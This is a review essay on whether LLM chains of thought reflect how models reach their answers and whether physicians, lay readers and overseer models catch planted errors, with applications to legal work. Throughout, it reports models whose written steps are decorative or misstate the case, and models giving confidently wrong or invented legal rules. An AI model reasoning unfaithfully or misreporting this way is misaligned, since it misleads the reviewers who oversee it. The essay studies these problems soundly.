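A stronger test would hide the question and show the model only its steps, or remove several related steps at once. Basu and Chakraborty concede that a model could use its steps and also be able to reach the answer another way, so their figures may overstate how much of the reasoning is decorative.

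Given this objection, a low causal density, such as the 10% in the first experiment or the 1.7% for Claude, does not show that the model's written steps played no part in its answer. These figures do mean that when a reviewer finds one wrong step, the model would usually have given the same answer without it. She has to judge for herself whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion.

### Changing a clinical fact in the question

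In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. In the main experiment, they edited the patient's age or sex, reversed a finding (from "reports fever" to "does not report fever") or changed its severity. They then checked whether the model's new reasoning steps mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed.

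Most of the models were small and old. Five were general open-weight models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Four were medical versions of models like these: BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B, Med42-8B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Two were reasoning models with 8 billion parameters, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. The three closed models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team had not stored the closed models' steps, so the chain-decoupling rate covers only the other 11.

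| After the edit | All 11 models | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps mention the new fact, answer stays the same | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Steps mention the new fact, answer changes | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| Steps omit the new fact, answer stays the same (chain-decoupling rate) | 72.9% | 50.9% |
| Steps omit the new fact, answer changes | 16.6% | 35.8% |

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 had a much lower chain-decoupling rate than the group, but its steps mentioned the new fact only slightly more often, after 13.4% of edits compared with 10.5% for all 11 models. Its rate was lower mainly because its answer more often changed without the steps mentioning the edit. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 25.6%, for a similar reason. It was right on only 24% of the original questions and changed its answer after most edits.

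The redundancy objection also applies here. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, including some they found ambiguous, neither said that the right answer had clearly changed. It was therefore usually reasonable for a model to keep its answer, because the rest of the case still supported the same option. The unchanged answer, which is one of the two things the chain-decoupling rate counts, is not evidence of a fault.

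Xu and colleagues argue that faithful steps should reflect a clinical change even when the answer stays the same, but this is too strict as a general rule. If a question asks which nerve a broken arm has damaged, good reasoning may never mention the patient's age, yet an edit to the age would count as decoupled. The decoupling rate would be more informative if it covered only edits to facts that the original steps cited.

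The steps often omit the new fact even when paraphrases count as mentions. The team's search for the new word would miss a paraphrase such as "a longer course of disease" for "chronic", so the researchers had another model judge whether the steps used the new fact in any form. The chain-decoupling rate was 74.3%, close to the original figure. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1, it was 48.4%.

Sometimes the steps even state the fact that the researchers replaced. Asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B answered acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's new steps still discussed acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug, although the word "acute" no longer appeared anywhere in the question. Redundant evidence can explain why the answer stayed the same, but not why the steps describe a different disease from the one in the question.

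This is the most serious kind of failure in the experiment for anyone who reads the steps. The chain-decoupling rate does not show how common it is, because it counts steps that repeat the old fact together with steps that only leave out the new one. The example suggests that the model matched the question to a familiar one and answered that instead. A patient whose record differs from a textbook case in one important detail could get the textbook diagnosis, with steps that describe the textbook patient. A doctor who compares the steps with the record can catch the false statement, unless she also misreads the record as the textbook case.

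The edits seldom changed the right answer, so the results show little about what happens when one detail is decisive. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a benchmark built to test this with 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. They report that models tend to keep the diagnosis that fitted the unedited case, even though the other evidence can't justify it once that detail has changed.

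Redundancy also does not excuse a change in the answer after an edit that should not have affected it. The two clinicians in Xu's study also rated 75 changed answers. One rated 17.3% of them harmful and the other 33.3%, and both rated the same 10 answers harmful. In one case, changing the patient's age or sex led the model to treat signs that suggested sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as non-urgent. Across the 11 models, 16.6% of edits changed the answer but were not mentioned in the steps. A doctor who reads only one version of the case would not see that the edited detail had changed the answer.

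### Changing a fact in the steps

Xu and colleagues also damaged the steps directly. They cut a chain of thought in half, deleted a step, altered a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models, including the closed ones, was about zero.

The models still had the whole question and could write more reasoning before they answered, so they could have repaired the damage. Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change in both directions. The researchers' comparison with direct answers is stronger evidence. The nine open-weight non-reasoning models did about as well without writing steps, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, so they did not generally need written steps for multiple-choice medical questions. They may still have used the steps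 when they wrote them.

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written steps drive the answer by putting a false fact into them. The researchers used LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, two small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model looked at a scan, wrote its reasoning and answered a closed question, usually with yes or no. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, for instance from an enlarged heart to a normal one. The researchers put the edited text in place of the model's own reasoning and had the model answer immediately.

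When the edited steps implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. Rewording the steps without changing any fact altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. These models' answers clearly depended on the content of the steps, which is evidence against the view that written steps never affect the answer.

Removal and replacement tests give different results partly because they change the reasoning in different ways. If a researcher deletes one of four findings that point to a diagnosis, the other three still point to it. If she replaces one with its opposite, the model has evidence against the diagnosis. A removal test therefore shows whether the model can reach the same answer without a step, while a replacement test shows whether the answer changes when the step's content does. A model's answer could change whenever a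 step is reversed, even if removing any single step would leave it the same.

The placement of the steps also mattered. When Bhowal and colleagues put the same edited text in the prompt, labelled as evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. They conclude that tests that supply the steps in the prompt understate how much a model depends on its own reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty also returned the steps to the model in a new prompt, which is another reason their figures for Claude and GPT-5.4 may be too low.

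The image experiment is also limited because the models' reasoning was short, averaging fewer than 11 words for LLaVA-Med and fewer than 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, a sentence stating that it is enlarged practically gives the answer, so changing that sentence is close to changing the answer directly. The result does not show that a model would follow an altered detail in the middle of a long differential diagnosis.

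The models also followed edits to some facts much less often than others. LLaVA-Med's answers followed 86.0% of edits to whether a finding was present, but only 17.2% of edits that swapped left and right. Bhowal and colleagues report that left-right edits had the least influence in both models, but for MedGemma this was true only when the edited text appeared as evidence in the prompt. When the text replaced the model's own reasoning, edits to density and location had less influence than left-right edits. The percentages are rough because there were only 29 left-right edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but they still give radiologists a reason to check the side given in the answer separately from the side given in the steps.

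### Legal answers

None of these five experiments used legal questions, and Basu and Chakraborty list legal analysis among the areas that still need testing. Applying this evidence to legal answers therefore means extrapolating from medicine and arithmetic.

The redundancy objection would apply to some legal questions more than others. In the limitation case, the rule, the discovery date and the filing date are all necessary. If a researcher removed the discovery date from both the question and the steps, and the model still confidently answered "in time", that would be good evidence that its answer did not rest on the date. By contrast, whether a driver took reasonable care may depend on his speed, the ice, the darkness and his worn tyres together. A model that still found him negligent without the fact about the tyres might be reasoning well, because the other facts could be enough.

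A question-editing test would be informative in the limitation case if the edit changed the correct answer. Moving the discovery from month 3 to month 1 makes the period end in month 25, a month before the client filed. If the model still answers "in time", it is wrong, and its steps may show where the error is. A lawyer can try this on her own file in a few minutes, though one result would be weak evidence about how the model handles other files.

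The mountain sickness example has a plausible legal counterpart. Suppose a legislature has recently cut a limitation period from three years to two, and most of the model's training data predates the change. A lawyer pastes the new section into her question, but the model's steps apply the three-year limit, which appears many times in its training data. This would be another wrong-rule error, but this time the question would contain the correct rule.

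## Whether reviewers notice faulty steps

A lawyer who has pasted the new section into her question can catch a model that applies the old three-year limit, because the correct rule is on the same screen. To test whether people do catch such errors, researchers take written steps with no known fault, introduce one error and record whether readers object.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch means little by itself, because a reviewer who objects to every step will catch them all. An experiment also has to count false alarms, which are objections to steps with no planted error.

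### Lay readers of moral arguments

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in reasoning about everyday moral situations. Their 800 participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so they were lay readers. Each saw one picture with a short description, a chain of thought, and a verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

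GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the original reasoning chains, which a newer model and human annotators checked. The researchers left some chains unchanged and made one of three changes to the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed a statement so it conflicted with the rest. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. The table gives the results from the revised 2026 edition.

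| Chain of thought | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement (1–7) | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

In clean chains, 15.5% of participants reported an error. Omissions raised that rate by only about 24 points, compared with more than 50 for contradictions and for invented details. To notice an omission, a reader has to work out what the argument needs and see that it is missing, whereas the other two types of error are visible on the page.

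Park and colleagues suggest that some participants thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Those participants may have been right, because ordinary arguments often leave out obvious premises. The 39.4% may therefore understate how well people spot omissions that matter. But participants knew from the question that there might be an error, and people reading without that prompt would probably catch fewer. The missing discovery date in the limitation case is harder to notice than most of these omissions, because a lawyer can't supply it from common sense and has to find it in the file.

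Participants who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as if there had been none. Their average trust was 3.12, compared with 3.23 for reasoning with no planted error and 1.99 among participants who reported the error. Even the two higher averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so these participants were not especially trusting. The comparison doesn't establish that missing an error kept trust up, because people inclined to trust the system may have read less closely.

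Of the participants shown an omission, 27.5% missed it and gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. The gap arises because participants missed omissions more often. Among those who missed the error, similar shares gave a high rating: about 45% for omissions, 47% for contradictions and 39% for hallucinations.

A verdict that seemed wrong made participants more suspicious of the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning contained a planted error. When the verdict matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, 31% of participants reported a planted omission and 4% reported an error in a clean chain. When it did not match, the figures rose to 48% and 27%. Some of those false alarms may have been fair, because even a tidy argument for a wrong moral conclusion arguably contains a mistake. An error like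 the wrong rule in the limitation case is therefore even harder to catch, because the answer there is right.

Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of chains with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% of neutral chains and 40.5% of chains with phrases such as "without doubt". These averages appear to include chains without errors, so confident wording may have made people less willing to object in general, without making them worse at telling flawed steps from sound ones.

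### Six ways to present the reasoning

A better format for the reasoning might help people find faults. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 adults from university classes, who were not reviewing work in their own profession. The problems were school arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions that required facts from several passages. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, which averaged fewer than four steps.

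In the error-finding part, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. The researchers counted an answer of "I cannot determine" as reporting an error. The last column shows how many participants chose each format as most helpful overall; five saw no difference.

| Format | Planted errors detected | False alarms | Correct step identified | Chosen as most helpful |
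|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several chains and a majority vote | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Smaller problems in order | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 | 11 |
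| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 | 7 |

Lim and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that people prefer formats that don't serve them best. The format people liked best, a plan followed by a solution, had a false-alarm rate of 19.2%, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. That is a difference of three responses, which could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.42). The preference was also slight, at 13 votes to 11.

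There is better evidence that plain steps helped people find where the error was. Participants who named a step chose the right one in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps, compared with 12 of 21 with a plan and solution. They also named the right type of error in 10 of the 21 cases where they had chosen the right plain step, but in none of the 12 with a plan and solution. Finding the right step matters to professionals because they have to correct errors as well as notice them.

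The detection rates, all above 90%, are probably much higher than a reviewer could achieve on real work. A participant who reads six versions of the same short problem can notice that one gives a different number, whereas a lawyer normally receives one memorandum and can compare it only with the sources.

### Physicians given altered advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. It was published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, and the preprint is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model, as well as their usual resources.

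The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered and 22 to receive them with errors planted in three of the six. According to the trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

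| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because both groups had the same advice on three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score implies a gap of about 23 points on the three altered cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the effect on physicians who read the faulty advice was probably even larger.

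The preprint attributes the difference to automation bias, but the trial cannot separate that from the loss of useful help, because the comparison group received error-free advice rather than no advice. Suppose, hypothetically, that physicians would score 75% on the altered cases without help and 90% with correct recommendations. Physicians who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice would still score 15 points lower than those given correct recommendations. A third group without recommendations would have shown how much of the gap came from following bad advice. Recording each physician's answer before and after the advice, as Chanda and colleagues did with dermatology physicians, would also have shown this.

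The trial also did not ask physicians to mark errors, so it can't show whether they missed the errors or noticed them but still failed to find the right diagnosis. Physicians did substantially worse with faulty recommendations than with good ones, even though they had training and were free to ignore the model. A hospital should not assume, then, that a course on AI is enough to protect patients from a model's errors.

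### A warning alongside the advice

The group then tested a possible remedy, behavioural nudges, which are changes in how people receive information that steer their decisions without restricting them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint that Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026, describes a randomized trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. As before, the physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult a model's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. This time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1.

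One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to give them a realistic expectation of how often it is right, and a warning specific to each case. For the warning, three language models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy, and the physician saw the average rating as a number and a coloured traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

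This is encouraging, but the interval runs from a very small benefit to a large one. The trial also tested the two parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one helped. Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light showed them which recommendations were doubtful according to other models, so they could have benefited from it without reading the written reasoning any more critically.

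The traffic light may work less well on errors a model makes on its own. When researchers alter one model's advice, three other models that reason correctly about the case should disagree with it. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and the light could then be green when the physician needs a warning. Bolla and colleagues cautioned against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Subtracting the 7.6 points from the 14.0 points in the earlier trial wouldn't show how much harm remains, because the trials used different models and made different comparisons.

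### How far experience protects

The physicians had only 20 hours of training in AI, while skill in their own field takes years to develop. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives earlier evidence on the value of that skill. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating but no reasoning. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

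| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did clearly better, but even the very experienced ones rated most of these mammograms wrongly. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. A hospital whose system rarely failed might therefore see little benefit from its senior staff until the system made a mistake. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones and do not show how the radiologists would have done alone, which is also a weakness of the first of Qazi's trials.

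A radiologist given only a rating has no argument to examine, but a study of skin diagnosis suggests that experienced doctors can resist bad advice when it comes with an explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with a diagnostic model and several types of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

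According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the department of the study's lead author, explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong and the explanation convincing. Medical students, who had clinical knowledge but less practice, deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did.

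The result supports the idea that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but the explanations don't account for all of it. Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and Columbia DBMI reports that language-model explanations shown first produced particularly strong deference. This supports Fok and Weld's warning about anchoring.

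Experience seems to protect reviewers from wrong advice more on some tasks than on others. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when a decision-support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Wrong advice affected trainees and fully trained clinicians differently, and clinicians' confidence did not rise or fall with the system's accuracy. In radiology, AuntMinnie reported that readers with more expertise accepted fewer incorrect suggestions.

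Together, these studies suggest that experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than beginners and lay people, at least when they look at the case first. The studies do not establish that professionals find faults in written steps, because a dermatologist who already recognizes a rash can reject a wrong diagnosis without reading the explanation.

### Models that check other models

Some organizations use a second language model to review the first one's work before it reaches a person. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how such an overseer responds to a procedural trace, a written account of the checks behind a recommendation. The experiment had no human reviewers. The overseers were three open-weight models and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which now have successors.

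In the 19 "compliance" items, compliance means only that a restaurant recommendation meets a list of requirements. In one item, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The assistant recommends either Le Sel, which qualifies, or Chateau West, which is too expensive. The overseer also sees extracts from customer reviews, including a complaint about an $80 meal, and must accept or reject the recommendation.

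The researchers varied the procedural trace. One condition had no trace, and another had a four-step summary in which the assistant was described as comparing the options with the reviews. A more detailed trace listed each requirement with a statement that the restaurant met it. The most detailed trace also included a claim that the assistant had re-examined one requirement, which for a wrong recommendation was the one the restaurant failed. All of this text came from a template, so the traces were not evidence that anyone had checked anything.

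The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the trace was. But when the review extracts did not identify the restaurant, the share of correct recommendations that the overseers wrongly rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a reviewer tells good work from bad from how readily she objects. Imagine that each recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that she rejects those above a threshold. Two numbers describe her behaviour:

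- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- criterion, *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means she separates good work from bad more clearly, and a lower *c* means she needs less suspicion to object.

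In the moral reasoning study, lay participants objected more readily when the verdict was wrong, but they did not get better at telling incomplete arguments from complete ones, as measured by *d′*. When the verdict was right, they objected to 31% of incomplete arguments (hits) and 4% of complete ones (false alarms), so *c* was about 1.1 and *d′* about 1.3. When the verdict was wrong, the rates were 48% and 27%, so *c* fell to about 0.3 and *d′* to about 0.6.

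For the AI overseers, *c* fell from −0.94 without a trace to −1.59 with a detailed one, while *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. This means they demanded more before approving. A longer trace contains more claims, so an overseer that tries to confirm each one is more likely to find one it can't confirm. For example, it may reject a good restaurant because no review explicitly confirms the service, even though missing confirmation doesn't show that the service is bad.

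The rise in false alarms is well supported, but the claim that sensitivity did not fall is less certain. The overseers caught nearly every error even when they saw no trace, so their hit rate could hardly rise. An overseer that became both stricter and somewhat worse at telling good work from bad could therefore produce much the same figures. The measured sensitivity (*d′*) also depends heavily on a handful of missed errors and on the statistical correction for rates near 100%.

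The effect varied greatly between models. The table shows how often they rejected correct recommendations.

| Overseer | No trace, reviews unlabelled | Most elaborate trace, reviews unlabelled | Most elaborate trace, reviews labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% | No significant rise with detail |
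| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% | No significant rise with detail |

When reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant's name, about 60% of the overseers' stated reasons for false alarms were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the labels eliminated this reason, but for the three open-weight models, false alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed. The overseer's confidence also didn't always reveal a mistake. Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

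The value of a stricter overseer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the overseers would miss 7 errors without a trace and none with a detailed one, but they would raise 300 false alarms instead of 195. The detailed trace would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could be true of a missed cancer, but each false alarm also sends correct work back to the professional whose time the overseer was meant to save.

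The overseers' near-perfect detection depended on always having the evidence in view. Park and colleagues asked six models to find the errors planted in their moral reasoning, and the models caught only 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate check, results also depended on the instructions. A model found 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the error types, with a 20% rate of false alarms in both cases. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the clean chains. So a law firm could usefully tell a checking model which kinds of fault to look for, as long as someone also measures how much good work it rejects.

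### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers know where a planted error is and can randomly decide who sees it, so they can measure whether readers miss omissions more than contradictions, or whether faulty advice lowers physicians' scores. Studies with planted errors don't measure how often a model makes those errors on its own. The number of errors that reach a client depends on how often the model makes them and how often reviewers miss them, as with the errors passed in the radiology trial, and also on the mix of error types.

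Suppose that 10 of every 100 memoranda contain one error each, and that reviewers miss errors at the rates of Park's lay participants. If the three types of error are equally common, reviewers miss about 4.2 of the 10. If eight of the 10 are omissions and the other two types occur once each, they miss about 5.5. Reviewers reading with the same care would miss more errors in the second case because more of them are omissions, which are harder for them to notice.

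Park and colleagues estimate that omissions were the most common natural error in the six models they profiled, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of chains. That agrees with Jiang and colleagues' account of long answers. But GPT-5.2 classified the errors, and the experiments with different prompts show how much a model's count of omissions can depend on what it is instructed to look for. Two annotators agreed with 92% of its classifications in a sample, which makes the estimate more credible for these moral scenarios but not for legal or medical work.

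Natural errors may also be harder to notice than planted ones. When a researcher reverses one sentence in a finished argument, the surrounding sentences still support the original claim, and a reviewer may notice the conflict. If a model misreads a discovery date, it may use the wrong date in every later step, so that the argument stays consistent. Qazi's group also chose errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify, which may not be true of a model's own errors. Planted errors can still be harder to notice, for instance when a researcher writes a more tempting mistake than the model would make.

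The error rate also matters. Physicians in both of Qazi's trials could see faulty advice in half of their cases, and Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of their last 40 cases. A reviewer whose model is wrong in one case out of 50 has less reason to expect an error and may check less carefully, so the results of these experiments can't simply be scaled down to that rate.

Studying natural errors avoids these problems but requires many more cases. The steps group in Spitzer's radiology trial, for example, saw only four diagnoses that GPT-4 itself got wrong. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, researchers would need about 2,000 case reviews to see how reviewers respond to 100 natural errors. Planting errors in half the cases would reduce that to 200.

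## How errors differ between kinds of professional task

The errors a model makes when researchers haven't induced them depend on the task. A model may recall a rule incorrectly, misapply the right rule, overlook a possibility when the evidence is thin, or accept a source that doesn't support the claim. Some of these errors show up as a wrong final answer, but others occur in reasoning that still reaches the right one.

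### Recalling the rule

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three consumer products on Indian contract law in early 2026: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. They turned decided cases into 60 short scenarios without names or dates. Ten concerned specific performance, where a court orders a party to carry out the contract. Indian judges once had discretion over this remedy, but a 2018 amendment made it the normal one, with some exceptions. The other 50 covered established contract law and served as controls.

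Each product had to give a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The main measure was:

- high-confidence error rate = wrong answers with a confidence score of 9 or 10 ÷ all cases

| Product | Wrong answers, all 60 cases | High-confidence errors | Wrong on the 50 control cases | Wrong on the 10 specific performance cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 (6.7%) | 4 | 3 |
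| Perplexity | 14 | 9 (15.0%) | 10 | 4 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 (31.7%) | 14 | 5 |

Meta AI gave a score of at least 9 every time it was wrong, so users could not have spotted its errors by looking for low scores. The prompt may have inflated the scores, because it told each product to answer as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict.

John and colleagues suggest that old judgments, which far outnumber recent ones in the training data, lead models to apply the law as it stood before the amendment. They present this as a hypothesis, since they could not look inside the products, and their results give it little support. Each product made most of its errors on the control cases, including 14 of Meta AI's 19 confident errors. All three products did worst on specific performance, but each got only one more case wrong there than on the ten cases about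 damages and contract terms. The amendment may have caused some of the confident errors, but it can't explain most of them.

One scenario asked whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court said in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024, leaving the point uncertain. Meta AI wrongly treated the question as settled, with a confidence of 10. A lawyer who looked up only the 2022 judgment could make the same mistake, so she would also need to check its later history.

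In the other scenario, a seller broke a contract, and the buyer hired someone else to complete the transaction and sued for the cost. The amended statute requires at least 30 days' written notice first, and the buyer had given none. Perplexity invented a seven-day period. A buyer who gave no notice loses under either rule, so a model could apply the invented rule and still reach the right verdict. A reader would then find the error only by comparing the stated rule with the statute, as with the wrong rule in the limitation case. The scoring rules sensibly counted an invented notice period as a failure.

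### Applying the rule to the facts

A model can make mistakes even when it is given the correct rule. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure, each supplied with the relevant law. GPT-4o did best. All five models are now old, so the error rates are out of date, but the classification of errors is still useful.

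People first read 120 chains of thought and sorted the faults in individual steps into three kinds. A step is a misinterpretation if it misreads, omits or misapplies part of the law or the facts. It is an irrelevant premise if it does not help answer the question, even if it is true. It is a factual hallucination if it contradicts the facts of the case or invents new ones. The researchers then classified how each chain ended.

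| Conclusion | Fault behind it | Does checking the answer reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | At least one false or irrelevant step | Yes |
| Wrong | Sound steps that leave out something necessary | Yes |
| Right | At least one false or irrelevant step | No |
| Right | Steps too incomplete to justify the conclusion | No |
| Right option | The model misstates what the option says | Only if the reader compares the wording |

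One question concerns Marla, who has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course. She isn't sure she wants the career it leads to, but has thought about working in Denver whether or not she finishes. A person is domiciled where she lives with the intent to remain indefinitely, which here means having no definite plan to leave. Many models reasoned that Marla must still be domiciled in Montana because the course lasts only two years. That is a misinterpretation, and the wrong answer reveals it. Another chain of thought called her intent "somewhat ambiguous" but correctly concluded that she is domiciled in Colorado. The grader marked the remark about ambiguity as a misinterpretation, because open-ended plans satisfy the test, and classed the result as a right conclusion from false premises.

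GPT-4o graded all 875 chains of thought from the five models, including its own. By its count, it chose the right option for 73.7% of the questions but reached it through error-free steps for only 44.5%, so about 40% of its right answers came with at least one faulty step. Reaching the right answer through faulty steps was the most common fault at the conclusion for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, the two strongest models. As models get more answers right, checking the answer will reveal a smaller share of their faulty steps unless the steps improve too.

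That 40% is probably too high. The fault in the second set of steps about Marla is debatable, since Mishra and colleagues describe her plans as ambiguous. GPT-4o also marked as faulty roughly 6% to 14% of the steps that people had judged sound. If it wrongly marked 10% of sound steps at random, about four in ten flawless five-step arguments would have at least one step marked faulty. When people graded GPT-4-turbo on 30 of the questions, they found a faulty step in only three of its 18 correct answers. When GPT-4o graded the same model on the full set, it found a faulty step in over 40% of the correct answers.

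Knowing where the errors occurred is more useful to a reviewer than knowing exactly how many there were. Most steps repeated the law and facts supplied with the question, but most errors occurred in the fewer steps that drew a new inference. Misinterpretation was by far the most common kind of error. A lawyer short of time should therefore concentrate on sentences like "she intends to leave after two years", where the model infers what the facts in the file mean in law.

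### Weighing incomplete evidence

Doctors often have to act before they have all the facts. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series with doctors on several tasks of this kind. The o1 models, released in late 2024, were among the first reasoning models and are now old. The table uses the preprint's figures, which differ slightly from the published ones (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*).

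| Task | Cases | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for difficult published cases | 143 | Right diagnosis listed in 78.3%, listed first in 52% | – |
| Choose the next test for those cases | Most of the 143 | Right test in 87.5% | – |
| Write up the reasoning at four stages of a simulated case | 20 | Perfect score for 78 of 80 write-ups | Perfect score for 28 of 80 (senior doctors) and 16 of 80 (residents) |
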